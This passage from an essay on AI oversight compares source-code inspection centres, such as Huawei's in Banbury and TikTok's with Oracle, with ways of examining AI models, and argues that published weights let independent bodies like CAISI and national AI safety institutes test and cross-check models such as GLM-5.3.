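Britain has long experience of inspecting a company's secrets without publishing them. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, opened a centre in Banbury where engineers with British security clearance could examine its source code. Huawei owned and funded the centre. From 2014 a board chaired by a British intelligence official supervised the work and published a report each year.

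The reports were often harsh. In 2019 the board described a product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, the library in which Heartbleed had gone unnoticed. With so many copies, it is hard to be sure that a fix has reached them all. The British authorities blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. The inspectors also could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks, and the board wrote that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before.

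So engineers paid by Huawei found serious faults, and the public learned of them because the government controlled the report. But the engineers could not make Huawei repair its products. In 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions would affect how it was made.

TikTok arranged something similar in the United States, where it hired the software company Oracle to inspect its source code at a centre in Maryland. In a 2024 court case, the US government said that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. TikTok would have changed much of the code by then. The centre does not seem to have published any account of faults like the British board's.

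Both centres were designed for source code. An AI developer that copied them would also have to let inspectors run the model, examine its internal values and train it further, under the kind of secure arrangement that Casper and colleagues propose.

### What only publication gives

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiners | What they can examine | What the public learns | Which systems it covers |
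|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | Usually the model's answers | What the developer and its partners announce | Those whose developers agree to wait |
| Government testing | The government | The model's answers, sometimes without safeguards | Named results in some reports, totals in others | Those the government selects and can obtain |
| Contracted evaluators | The developer | Whatever the contract allows, including internal records | Whatever the contract allows | Those whose developers sign a contract |
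| Huawei's centre | Huawei, under British supervision | Source code | The board's yearly findings, without the code | Huawei's equipment in British networks |
| Published weights | Nobody | The weights, but no internal records | Anything an examiner wants to publish | Any released model that somebody wants to test |

Private access can go deeper than publication, because it can include records, training data and staff. Its main weakness is that examiners need permission. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could not control who examined GLM-5.3. CAISI published an assessment on September 17 and Anthropic published one on September 29. Irregular's results appeared in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30 and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超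 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai would have been unlikely to hire Anthropic, a competitor, or CAISI, which belongs to a rival government.

Several examiners can also check each other's results. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Britain's AISI reached the same conclusion that month from its own short tasks, although the model did less well on AISI's simulated networks. A third group that doubts both institutes can download the same weights and test them itself, now or in ten years.

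A government could provide some of this for closed models. It could choose the auditors, let them publish without the developer's approval, and require the developer to keep an unchanged copy of each model so a second team can repeat the tests. The public would then have to trust the government's choice of auditors. Someone who suspects CAISI of favouring American companies can rerun its questions on GLM-5.2, but cannot get the versions of the American models that CAISI tested with their safeguards switched off.
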